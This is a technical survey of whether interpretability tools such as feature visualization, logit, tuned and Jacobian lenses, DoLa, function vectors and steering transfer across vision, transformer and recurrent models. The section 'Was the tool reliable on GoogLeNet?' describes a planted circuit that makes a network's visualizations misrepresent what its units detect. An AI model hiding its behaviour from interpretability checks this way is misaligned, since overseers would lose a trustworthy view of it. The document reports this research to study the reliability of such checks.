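Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the Fourier recipe fails on ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer, however many random transformations they added. To find out why, they made ten synthetic images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on the transformer and averaged their frequency spectra. The synthetic images had far more high-frequency energy than natural images do. Those from two older convolutional networks, LeNet and VGG, did not show this excess.

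Why the noise gets through is not settled. Olah and colleagues had suspected pooling layers and strided convolutions (filters that skip positions), because both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. These can't fully explain the noise, since a standard vision transformer has no pooling between its layers and takes large strides only once, when it cuts the image into patches. Fel and colleagues suggest that the low-frequency boost is too weak for very deep models. A comparison of layers within a single network is consistent with this. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied feature visualization to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got clear pictures from early convolutional layers with a naive version of the method, needing heavier regularization only in deeper layers.

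Training also affects how useful synthetic images are. Zimmermann and colleagues included two versions of ResNet-50 in a large human study, one of them trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a classifier. Participants saw pictures that strongly or weakly excite a unit, then chose which of two new photographs excites it more. Synthetic pictures from the robust version helped them significantly more than those from the ordinary one, although both versions have the same architecture.

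As a control, another group of participants in the same study saw real ImageNet photographs instead of synthetic pictures. They chose correctly about 80% of the time on all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not significant. With synthetic pictures, scores tended to fall as the networks became more accurate classifiers. If units in newer networks were just harder to understand, scores with photographs should have fallen too, so the synthetic pictures are probably responsible for much of the decline. Zimmermann and colleagues had adjusted the number of steps and the strength of one regularizer for each network, so a mismatch in those two settings is an unlikely cause, but they could not revisit the rest of the procedure. They also made no synthetic pictures for vision transformers because there was no accepted method.

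### Fixing the spectrum

The repair by Fel and colleagues, called MACO, replaces the preference for low frequencies with a hard constraint. Every wave in a Fourier transform has a magnitude r, its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore sets all the magnitudes to their average over natural images and optimizes only the phases:

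φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))))],

where τ is a random transformation and E is the average over such transformations. High-frequency energy can't accumulate, because the program never changes r. The method needs no λ, and only two kinds of transformation, random crops and added noise.

Fel and colleagues deliberately avoided a stronger remedy, which is to use a generative model trained on photographs to restrict the search to realistic images. This gives attractive results on large networks, but the generator can add details that the unit does not respond to. If the picture for a "dog" unit shows a complete dog with a collar, the unit may respond to collars, or the generator may have added one because dogs in photographs often wear them. Olah and colleagues had already warned of this problem. MACO's average spectrum also comes from natural images, but it contains no objects.

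MACO beat the Fourier recipe on every automatic score that Fel and colleagues computed. For example, six other classifiers assigned the intended class to 82% to 97% of the MACO pictures made from ResNet50V2, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier pictures. For the standard vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% for MACO and 25% to 62% for Fourier. Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people to judge which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would excite a unit more. MACO's pictures helped, but the Fourier pictures were not significantly better than no pictures in an analysis that pooled VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The transformer remained significantly harder to interpret than the other two, so MACO didn't close the gap between architectures.

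### A recipe for vision transformers

A year earlier, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues had obtained readable pictures from vision transformers without fixing the spectrum (*What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, 2022). They used a total variation penalty, shifts of up to 32 pixels, random colour changes, and noise that faded out during optimization, and they averaged each step over eight altered copies of the image.

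Success depended on where in the network Ghiasi and colleagues applied the method. In ViT-B/16, the MLP in each block expands a patch's 768 numbers to 3,072 before compressing them again. Images for units in the expanded layer showed recognisable textures and objects, but images for keys, queries and values were mostly high-frequency noise, especially in deep layers. Ghiasi and colleagues think the network packs too many concepts into the 768 numbers for any one number to have a clear meaning. If they are right, the noise reflects how the transformer stores information, and a better regularizer would not help much.

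They applied the recipe to 38 models, including Swin and other variants, which is wide coverage for a tool of this kind. But their evidence is a gallery of images, with no numerical comparison against other methods. Zimmermann and colleagues declined to use the recipe because they found one of its steps hard to justify. Its settings don't carry over unchanged either. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) reused the method with a learning rate ten times higher for CLIP and MAE than for the other models. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also reports success with one framework on both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

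### Matching real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found MACO's pictures repetitive and hard to read on newer networks. Their method matches the network's responses to real images instead of maximizing the activation. It records how strongly each channel responds at each position in a set of reference images, 50 in their experiments. It then adjusts the synthetic image until each channel's responses, sorted by size, match the sorted responses to the reference images. A picture tiled with dozens of dog eyes would not match, because real photographs don't produce so many strong "eye" responses at once.

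The table shows readability, measured as the percentage of pictures that CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, classified correctly.

| Network that the pictures came from | Real photographs | Fourier recipe | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 65.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 |
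| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 |

In a study with 58 people, human judgments matched the ranking from CLIP. Participants rated VITAL's pictures higher, and the labels they wrote for those pictures were closer to the true class.

How far MACO trails VITAL is less certain. ResNet50 assigned only 29% of its MACO images to the class they were optimized for, whereas in the original study six outside classifiers recognized at least 82% of the images from ResNet50V2. The two studies used different networks, but they also used different settings. Fel and colleagues made images 512 pixels wide, while Görgün and colleagues used 224 pixels for the results in the table. When Görgün and colleagues tried 1,024, ResNet50's figure fell to 2%. They also set VITAL's layer weights separately for each network, using 100 for the last block of DenseNet121 and 0.1 for that of ViT-L-32, but took MACO's transformations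 from the original paper. Unequal tuning could therefore explain some of the gap.

A more serious doubt is whether VITAL's pictures show what the unit detects. For a class such as "tiger", the reference images are random photographs with that label, and the basic loss has no term for the activation of the tiger unit. Matching the network's responses to photographs of tigers should produce a recognisable tiger even if the tiger unit responded only to stripes. For units inside the network, VITAL addresses this by weighting the responses with layer-wise relevance propagation, so that features irrelevant to the unit count for less. When Görgün and colleagues tried the same weighting on class units, the picture for "agaric" lost the mushroom's stem and kept the cap. They describe this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the model. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures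 more often than real photographs, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of faithfulness.

The learned image prior has also returned. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic images step by step, and push each step towards higher activation of the chosen feature. In place of a single best image they aim to draw samples from

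q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is the generator's probability for an image, s(x) the feature's activation and β the strength of the push. They tested 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, after tuning each method to reach similar activations. Four human raters gave the pictures an average of 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.92 for MACO's. Matching the activations ensures that the realistic pictures do excite the feature, but not that everything in them contributes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns to which the model responds.

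### Was the tool reliable on GoogLeNet?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) disputes an assumption behind all of this, that feature visualization worked on the network it was built for. The paper first shows that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show anything. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that detects whether the input is a natural image or an image being optimized for a visualization, and routes the two differently. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

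Their test on the unmodified GoogLeNet matters more here, since few networks contain such a trap. A visualization that explains how the network recognises cats should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats throughout the layers. They measured this similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. The visualizations' scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

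One likely reason is that optimized pictures push units far beyond their normal range. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives an example from a video model, V-JEPA 2, combined with a model of brain responses. A picture optimized for a brain area that responds to faces produced a predicted response about four times as strong as a photograph of a face did.

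Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least, and its activation on both, guarantees almost nothing about its response to other images. Another unit could have the same two extremes but respond quite differently to everything else, so a user can't even be sure whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, and trained units may be far more predictable than the theorem guarantees. It also applies to neural networks in general, so it can't explain why the synthetic images got worse on newer ones.

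Whether the tool failed to transfer depends on what it was used for. The Fourier recipe failed to transfer as a way of making readable pictures, since it produced them on GoogLeNet but produced noise on ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer. As an account of how a network processes natural images, it had already failed on GoogLeNet, so there was no success to transfer. Helping people predict a unit's response is an intermediate case. Earlier experiments, which Zimmermann and colleagues extended, found that the pictures help on GoogLeNet, but no more than photographs that strongly excite the unit.

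Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and running their similarity test on every new method. VITAL would probably do well on the test, since it optimizes something close to what the test measures, but they stress that passing doesn't guarantee a method is reliable. Photographs that strongly activate a neuron are a safer starting point for an unfamiliar network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that such photographs helped people more than synthetic images did on every network where both were available, although people's accuracy dropped sharply when the photographs they had to judge produced less extreme activations.

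## Do language-model tools tested on a few transformers work on other transformers?

Several well-known language-model tools failed when moved from one transformer to another, although wrong settings and one scoring mistake make it hard to tell how many of the failures are real. Moving a tool between transformers looks like an easier test than moving an image tool to a new architecture, because the models share the same layout of attention, MLPs and a residual stream. They differ in size, training data, vocabulary and smaller details such as how they normalise activations, but a tool that relied only on the general design should still work.

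### Three ways to read an unfinished prediction

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, on GPT-2. A transformer makes its prediction by normalising the residual stream after the last layer and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same two steps to the stream h(ℓ) at an earlier layer ℓ:

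logit lens = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ))).

The result is a list of likely next tokens, as if the model had stopped at that layer. The lens assumes that layer ℓ holds a running prediction and that it represents "Paris" by the same direction as the last layer. The shared residual stream makes this plausible, but training doesn't enforce it. An early layer could store "Paris" along a different direction that later layers convert, and the lens would then return noise.

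Something like this seems to happen in the early layers of many models. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, counted how often the lens's top token was the right answer to short prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". On Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, it was never right in layers 0 to 15, and accuracy rose sharply only between layers 18 and 24. Yet a small trained network placed in front of the unembedding matrix could complete 91% of the sequences at layer 5. This suggests that the information was there in a form the lens couldn't read, although the trained network may have worked out answers that the model had not yet computed. The lens also found nothing readable in the first 70 to 80% of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the layers where it fails are at least predictable across these families.

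In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a repair. Its trained map for each layer consists of a matrix A(ℓ) and an offset b(ℓ), which translate the stream into the last layer's coordinates:

tuned lens = softmax(W · norm(A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))).

Training adjusts A and b until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. When Billa trained a tuned lens for Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on geography questions at layer 22 rose from 26% to 70%. The plain lens should reproduce the model's own prediction at the last layer, but on a Qwen model its accuracy there fell almost to zero, which Billa attributes to a mismatch in normalisation. The same drop occurred on Gemma, but the tuned lens removed it only on Qwen.

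Because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, it can learn to predict that output from early hints instead of showing what the layer contains. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The learned matrix did almost nothing there. The tuned lens scored better than the logit lens only because of the offset b, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about the particular text.

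### The Jacobian lens, on Claude and elsewhere

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, proposed a third lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is based on a causal question: if the activation at this layer changed slightly, which words would the model become more likely to say, now or later in the text? A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that answers this for one prompt and one pair of positions. The lens averages these matrices,

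J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 stretches of text. It then computes

Jacobian lens = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h(ℓ))).

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, this method is the logit lens. Averaging separates what a direction generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses that direction on a particular prompt. Because J isn't trained to predict the output, it is less likely to give an answer that the model hasn't yet computed at layer ℓ.

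To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one example, the intermediate step is Mars and the answer is "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way up, and the logit lens produced fragments of words until 58%. The Jacobian lens found the intermediate concept more reliably on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On the multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as erasing the direction from either of the other lenses. But through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

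Gurnee and colleagues developed their recipe on Sonnet 4.5, confirmed their main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6, so every model in the study is a version of Claude. They also compared variants of the recipe on Sonnet 4.5 with the same six sets of prompts. The variants performed so similarly that picking the best one could have overfitted the recipe to that model only slightly.

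The best outside evidence comes from Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic invited, Nanda reports replicating the original paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from another company. Nanda also explains why the Jacobian lens should work better than the logit lens. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball" because it may be useful later, although it is very unlikely to be the next word. The Jacobian lens can detect this because it counts effects on later tokens.

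Nanda doubts that all the finer properties will hold in other models, and has already found one difference between Claude and Qwen. When Claude is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the intermediate concept is France and the answer is Paris. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept for another changed the output much more often than swapping the answer did, which is good evidence that the model works in two steps. On some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the lens to compare language models with vision and video models.

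A test on GPT-2 was much less favourable to the Jacobian lens. A self-described beginner compared it with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium (124 and 355 million parameters) and posted the results on a forum. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict, over 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on the small model. On the medium model it did better at just one of 23 layers, where the two were practically tied. It also did worse at predicting the following five tokens, which is closer to what it was designed for.

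The Jacobian lens also predicts the next token less well than the logit lens on Claude, so the same result here is not a failure to transfer. The result for later tokens is harder to dismiss, though on the small model it comes from a single layer. The beginner fitted the lens on 30 sequences, and later on 150, while Anthropic used 1,000. The smaller number is probably not the main problem, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten sequences were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5.

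A default setting that is harmless on the model a tool was developed on can be a poor choice on another. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of every sequence improved the lens's typical rank in the early layers of GPT-2 small from 8,320 to 408, although the lens still lost every comparison. On Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first several tokens had made no meaningful difference. GPT-2 has a few activation dimensions with abnormally large values, which may have distorted the average.

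The same experiments also produced a false success. Deleting all but the largest 1% of the entries in J made the Jacobian lens win at seven of the 11 layers of GPT-2 small. But the winning version's top tokens across all 60 prompts were just nine filler tokens, such as commas, and common tokens rank well whatever the text is. The Jacobian lens did best on a test of recovering a hidden intermediate step. Nobody has yet run that test on GPT-2, and models this small may not take many such steps.

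### DoLa beyond the first Llama

Researchers also use lenses as parts of other tools. DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, uses the logit lens to make a model more truthful without retraining it. The idea is that factual knowledge enters the prediction mainly in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises late is more likely to be factually right. At every step, DoLa reads a set of earlier layers with the logit lens and picks the layer P whose prediction differs most from the final one. It then scores each plausible token x by

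log [q(final, x) / q(P, x)],

where q(final, x) and q(P, x) are the probabilities of x at the final layer and at layer P. The user chooses which layers are candidates, and a cutoff α that determines how improbable a token must be before DoLa rules it out.

The original DoLa study reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) reran DoLa on ten models from seven families, using two multiple-choice tests. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the single correct option the highest probability. In FACTOR, the model has to choose the correct continuation of a news text. The table shows accuracy in percent, using the best settings found for each model.

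| Model | TruthfulQA MC1, plain | TruthfulQA MC1, DoLa | FACTOR, plain | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
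| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

Only Llama 1 7B, from the family on which Chuang and colleagues developed DoLa, gained clearly on both tests. It gained six points on MC1, while the other nine models lost just under one point on average. (The appendix gives different scores without DoLa for three of the models, and by those, Qwen 2 7B gained slightly.) Too little tuning can't explain this, because Da Silva and colleagues tried four sets of candidate layers and six values of α, then chose the winner by the same score they report, which would inflate DoLa's results if anything. DoLa also doesn't simply help weak models, since OLMo had about as low an MC1 score as Llama 1 and gained nothing.

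Even on Llama 1, DoLa's success is less secure than it first appeared, because Chuang and colleagues made a scoring error. Researchers usually score an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are never positive, so extra tokens can't raise the total. Chuang and colleagues instead added up DoLa's contrast values without first turning them into probabilities with a softmax. Da Silva and colleagues found that these values were all positive, so every extra token raised an answer's score. On TruthfulQA the correct answer is sometimes the longest, and in those cases the error helped DoLa choose it.

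To show how much this could matter, they left out DoLa, made a plain model's token scores positive, added 20 to each, and summed them in the same faulty way. This raised Llama 1 7B's MC1 score to 32%, the same as DoLa achieves with correct scoring, and OLMo's from 25% to 34%. DoLa appears to improve six of the ten models under the faulty scoring, but four of those gains disappear or nearly disappear when the scoring is corrected, leaving only Llama 1 7B and Pythia. A bad metric can make a tool seem to transfer when it doesn't. The correction also changed the best settings for Llama 1 7B, whose MC1 score improves over the plain model's only at α = 0, not at the original study's value of 0.1.

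Da Silva and colleagues blame DoLa's weak results on its assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. Using the logit lens, they found that correct and incorrect answers both stayed improbable for many layers and then rose sharply in probability at the same layer. Earlier layers therefore contain little that could separate a true answer from a false one. This explains why DoLa has so little effect on most models, but it explains less well why Llama 1 still benefits, because they report the same pattern for nearly all the models they plotted.

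### Function vectors and task vectors on 36 models

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it answers "slow". Two groups of researchers found they could compress such examples into a single vector, insert it into a prompt without examples, and get the model to perform the task.

The recipe for a task vector, from Hendel and colleagues (2023), is the simpler of the two. The researcher runs a prompt with examples, copies the residual stream at one layer, and overwrites the stream at the same layer in a prompt without examples. A function vector, from Todd and colleagues (2024), takes three steps:

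1. Average the output of each attention head over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Rank the heads by their causal effect. For each head, run prompts whose examples are randomly paired and therefore useless, replace the head's output with its average, and measure how far this restores the correct answer.
3. Add up the averages of the top n heads and add the sum, multiplied by a strength λ, to the residual stream at one layer.

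Both recipes assume that some layer will respond to the vector. Function vectors also assume that a small number of heads carry the task.

Da Silva and colleagues tested these methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included naming antonyms, forming the past tense, naming capitals and translating words. They divided each model's accuracy with the vector by its accuracy with five examples in the prompt, so that a model's weakness at a task would not count as a failure of the tool. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs that reached each level of this ratio.

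| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, settings searched | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Copying the original settings to new models works badly, but searching for new settings fixes many of the failures. At the 90% level, the search raises the success rate from 20% to 52% of the pairs. These figures are optimistic because the search picked the best result on the same 50 word pairs used to measure the reported accuracy.

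The table also doesn't show which method is better, because the ranking depends on how much tuning each receives. In a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, the search for function vectors covered eight values of n, eight of λ and every layer, or 2,048 combinations. Task vectors have only the layer to choose, which gives 32 combinations. With the original settings, function vectors had two values of n and every layer, or 64 combinations, and they did worse than task vectors in this more even comparison. The comparison is also approximate because Da Silva and colleagues had to leave Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the task-vector tests because of software changes.

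The clearest sign of dependence on a development model is the number of heads needed to build a function vector. Todd and colleagues studied GPT-J in depth and found that about ten heads were usually enough. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-J on the task of naming capitals, where two of its 448 heads gave nearly the best result. On the same task, the vector for Mistral-7B v0.3 had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Testing only 2 or 16 heads would have suggested that function vectors don't work on Mistral, when only the claim that a few heads are enough was false there.

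Even after the full search, almost a quarter of the pairs stayed below half of the five-example accuracy. Translating from English was hard to steer in many models, and the best layer varied widely with both model and task. Task vectors worked reasonably well in GPT-J on all the tasks but failed on many of them in Qwen2-7B.

### Can a lens predict where steering will work?

Because the results are so uneven, a quick way to predict whether a tool will work on a given model would be useful. Two papers from April 2026 examined whether the logit lens could do this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

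Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, and built a steering vector for each concept by subtracting the average activations for one answer from those for the other. Steering had the largest effect on the concepts that the lens read accurately at some layer. Across five models, the rank correlation between peak lens accuracy and the steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation is trivial, because most concepts that the lens can't read at all can't be steered either, so they cluster at zero. Among concepts with at least 10% lens accuracy, the correlation was still above 0.8 on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, but only about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B.

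The logit lens also helped choose which layer to steer. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five types of prompt. The tuned lens, which reads more from the middle layers, found the best layer for only one. Billa's explanation is that a steering vector has to pass through the model's own unembedding to affect the answer, and the logit lens measures exactly that. Steering at the middle layer, the usual rule, had no effect in a test that tried to change "London" answers to "Paris" on Gemma-2-2B and a small OLMo 2 model.

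*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Nadaf counted a task as steerable if steering succeeded on more than 10% of the test items, and as readable if the lens, at its best layer, ranked the correct token in its top ten on more than 10% of them. Most of the 72 combinations of task and model were both, but ten were only steerable and three were only readable. On base Llama, adding the capital-city vector at layer 4 produced up to 88% accuracy, while the lens found the capital in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

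Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, so different models can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also used different kinds of vector. Billa's vectors push towards a particular answer, such as "Spanish", so they work best where the model's activations are already in output coordinates. A function vector seems to work more like an instruction, such as "name the capital", which the remaining layers carry out. Consistent with this, Nadaf found that function vectors worked best in early layers, and that reading them through the lens gave meaningless tokens even when they steered with over 90% accuracy. Billa's advice not to attempt steering when lens accuracy stays below 5% is therefore reasonable for vectors that push towards an answer, but could wrongly rule out function vectors.

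The measurements in Nadaf's study probably exaggerate the gap between steering and the lens. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in a short generated text, usually up to five tokens, but the lens had to find the answer's token at a single position. For capitals on Llama, the lens did best at layer 32, the last layer, where its output should match the model's own next-token prediction. Its accuracy there was only 5.6%, so the unsteered model was rarely about to name the capital as its next token, and there may have been little for the lens to find. On the same model, Billa's lens gave the correct answer to 68% of a different set of geography questions.

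Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens, which could rescale and shift each dimension but not mix them. It made only one of 14 such cases readable (this check counted 14 cases where the main table has ten). A small trained network recovered the answer in five of the ten, and no method tried could read the other five. On the task of naming an object's colour, the network had the right answer among its top ten over 80% of the time on every model. But an identical control network trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because both had only learned which colours were common.

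The models may also respond to function vectors in different ways. Steering the instruction-tuned Mistral on the colour task raised the share of answers the lens could read from 1% to 92%. On base Llama, steering worked for capitals and first letters, yet the lens could still read almost none of the answers. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write the answer into Mistral's residual stream but redirect attention or MLPs in Llama and Gemma. However, if the steered Llama names the capital as its next token, the lens has to show it at the last layer. The low reading suggests that the answer often came a token or two later, or began with a different token from the one Nadaf looked for. Differences in vocabulary between model families can cause such token mismatches, and Billa had to correct one for digits on Mistral. The apparent difference in mechanism may therefore be partly a difference in how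 the models phrase or tokenize their answers.

### Why such similar models differ

Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation of the variation in the models' number of layers and heads, attention type, vocabulary size, activation function and context length, but found no pattern. The one outlier was Gemma 2 9B, which was trained partly to imitate a larger model. Unlike with the other models, the logit lens gives its top token a probability close to 1 in the earliest layers.

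They also suspected the second stage of training that many recent models go through, which uses better data and a low learning rate. They could check this only in OLMo, whose developers had released intermediate checkpoints. The sudden late rise in answer probabilities that undermines DoLa was already present after 100 billion training tokens, long before the second stage. The pattern can therefore arise without that stage, though the stage could still contribute to it in other models.

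On average, training a model to follow instructions made function vectors work better, especially with many attention heads, but made task vectors work worse. The same change can therefore help one tool and harm another, even when both are supposed to extract the same task.

Size has a clearer effect, and the Pythia models allow a fairly clean test of it because they share their training data and general design. Billa could steer 5 of 23 concepts in the smallest of five Pythia models (160 million parameters) and 9 in the largest (6.9 billion). The correlation between lens accuracy and steering rose from 0.42 to 0.86 between the same two models, so a test on only the smallest would have made the lens look like a mediocre predictor of steering. Da Silva and colleagues also found that task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven of the models they tested that had at least 13 billion parameters.

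Some failures reflect limits in what the model can do. In Nadaf's tests, steering worked best on tasks that the model could already partly do without examples or steering, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model. The function vector for naming a word's category (such as "animal" for "dog") succeeded 90% of the time on base Gemma and 9% on base Llama. One possible explanation is that the vector only redirects existing abilities, and Llama rarely answers this kind of prompt on its own.

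Retuning fixes some of these failures but not others. Mistral needed 128 heads, a real difference between models, but the method worked with a larger n, so only the default failed to transfer. No setting that Da Silva and colleagues tried made DoLa useful on most models, which suggests that the method itself relies on a false assumption. The function-vector failures that remained after the full search are still unexplained. These models may not form a compact representation of the task, or the representation may be somewhere the recipe doesn't cover. The released models differ in too many ways to tell which.

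## What happens when attention is replaced or the design changes more deeply?

Tools that only read or edit the residual stream have worked on recurrent language models with few changes, although their effects are sometimes weaker. Researchers have had to rebuild tools that rely on attention weights, on MLPs or on a separate rule for each operation, and the rebuilt versions don't always measure the same thing. They have also begun to build tools for the recurrent state itself, but so far these tools work on some models and fail on others.

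### How a recurrent model writes and reads

Simple linear attention adds to a fixed-size state at every token and never removes anything. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) explains that this causes interference. The more the model writes into the state, the more often a query meant for one value also picks up others with similar keys.

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models, reduces interference by correcting the state as it writes. For a new token with key k and value v, it does three things:

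1. It multiplies the whole state by a factor α between 0 and 1, so that old content fades.
2. It looks up k in the faded state to see which value is already there.
3. It subtracts that value from v and adds the difference under the key k, scaled by a second factor β between 0 and 1.

As a formula,

S(t) = αS(t − 1) + β[v − αS(t − 1)k]kᵀ,

and the layer reads the result with the token's query, as S(t)q(t). The model computes α and β afresh from each token.

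Suppose values are single numbers, k has length 1, and the state currently returns 10 for k. With α = 0.9, β = 1 and a new value of 4, the 10 fades to 9 and the model adds 4 − 9 = −5. A later query equal to k then returns 4, whereas simple linear attention would have returned 14. With β = 0.5, the query would return 6.5, halfway between the faded value and the new one.

Information is harder to trace in Gated DeltaNet than in a transformer. A transformer keeps every token's key and value, so an analyst can see how strongly token 50 draws on token 7. In Gated DeltaNet, token 7's contribution has been fading for 43 steps by token 50, and tokens with similar keys may have overwritten part of it. How well a tool transfers therefore depends largely on which parts of the model it uses.

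| What the tool uses | Examples | What a recurrent model offers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | steering vectors, lenses, probes | the same kind of stream |
| Particular weight matrices or operations | fact editing, relevance propagation | different matrices and operations |
| Attention weights or heads | attention knockout, rollout, function vectors | no ready-made weights, and heads only in some designs |
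| Stored state | state steering, dictionaries of state updates | a fixed-size state, which pure transformers lack |

### Steering, the tuned lens and truth probes

Paulo and colleagues tested three residual-stream tools on Mamba and RWKV. For steering, their best comparison pairs a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset. They also gave both models the same chat training. The test used two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. For each behaviour, the steering vector was the average activation on answers that showed it minus the average on answers that didn't.

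Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in the transformer, BTLM (for hallucination). Because these maxima are for different behaviours, the gap between them is little evidence of an architectural difference. Mamba did respond somewhat less than BTLM on many of the behaviours, and neither model responded much on sycophancy. In a larger pair of models, RWKV-v5 responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more predictably, while Llama 2's response didn't always grow with the strength of the steering vector. This comparison is weaker because the two models were trained on different data.

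The tuned lens also ran without modification, but its predictions were worse on Mamba than on Pythia or RWKV at the same relative depth, for every size tested. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the cause is Mamba's use of the same matrix for input and output, which also distorted the logit lens's predictions in early layers. This explanation is less convincing for the tuned lens, because its trained maps could in principle convert input coordinates into output coordinates. Mamba may instead form its predictions later in the network. A transformer that also uses one matrix for input and output would have been a useful control.

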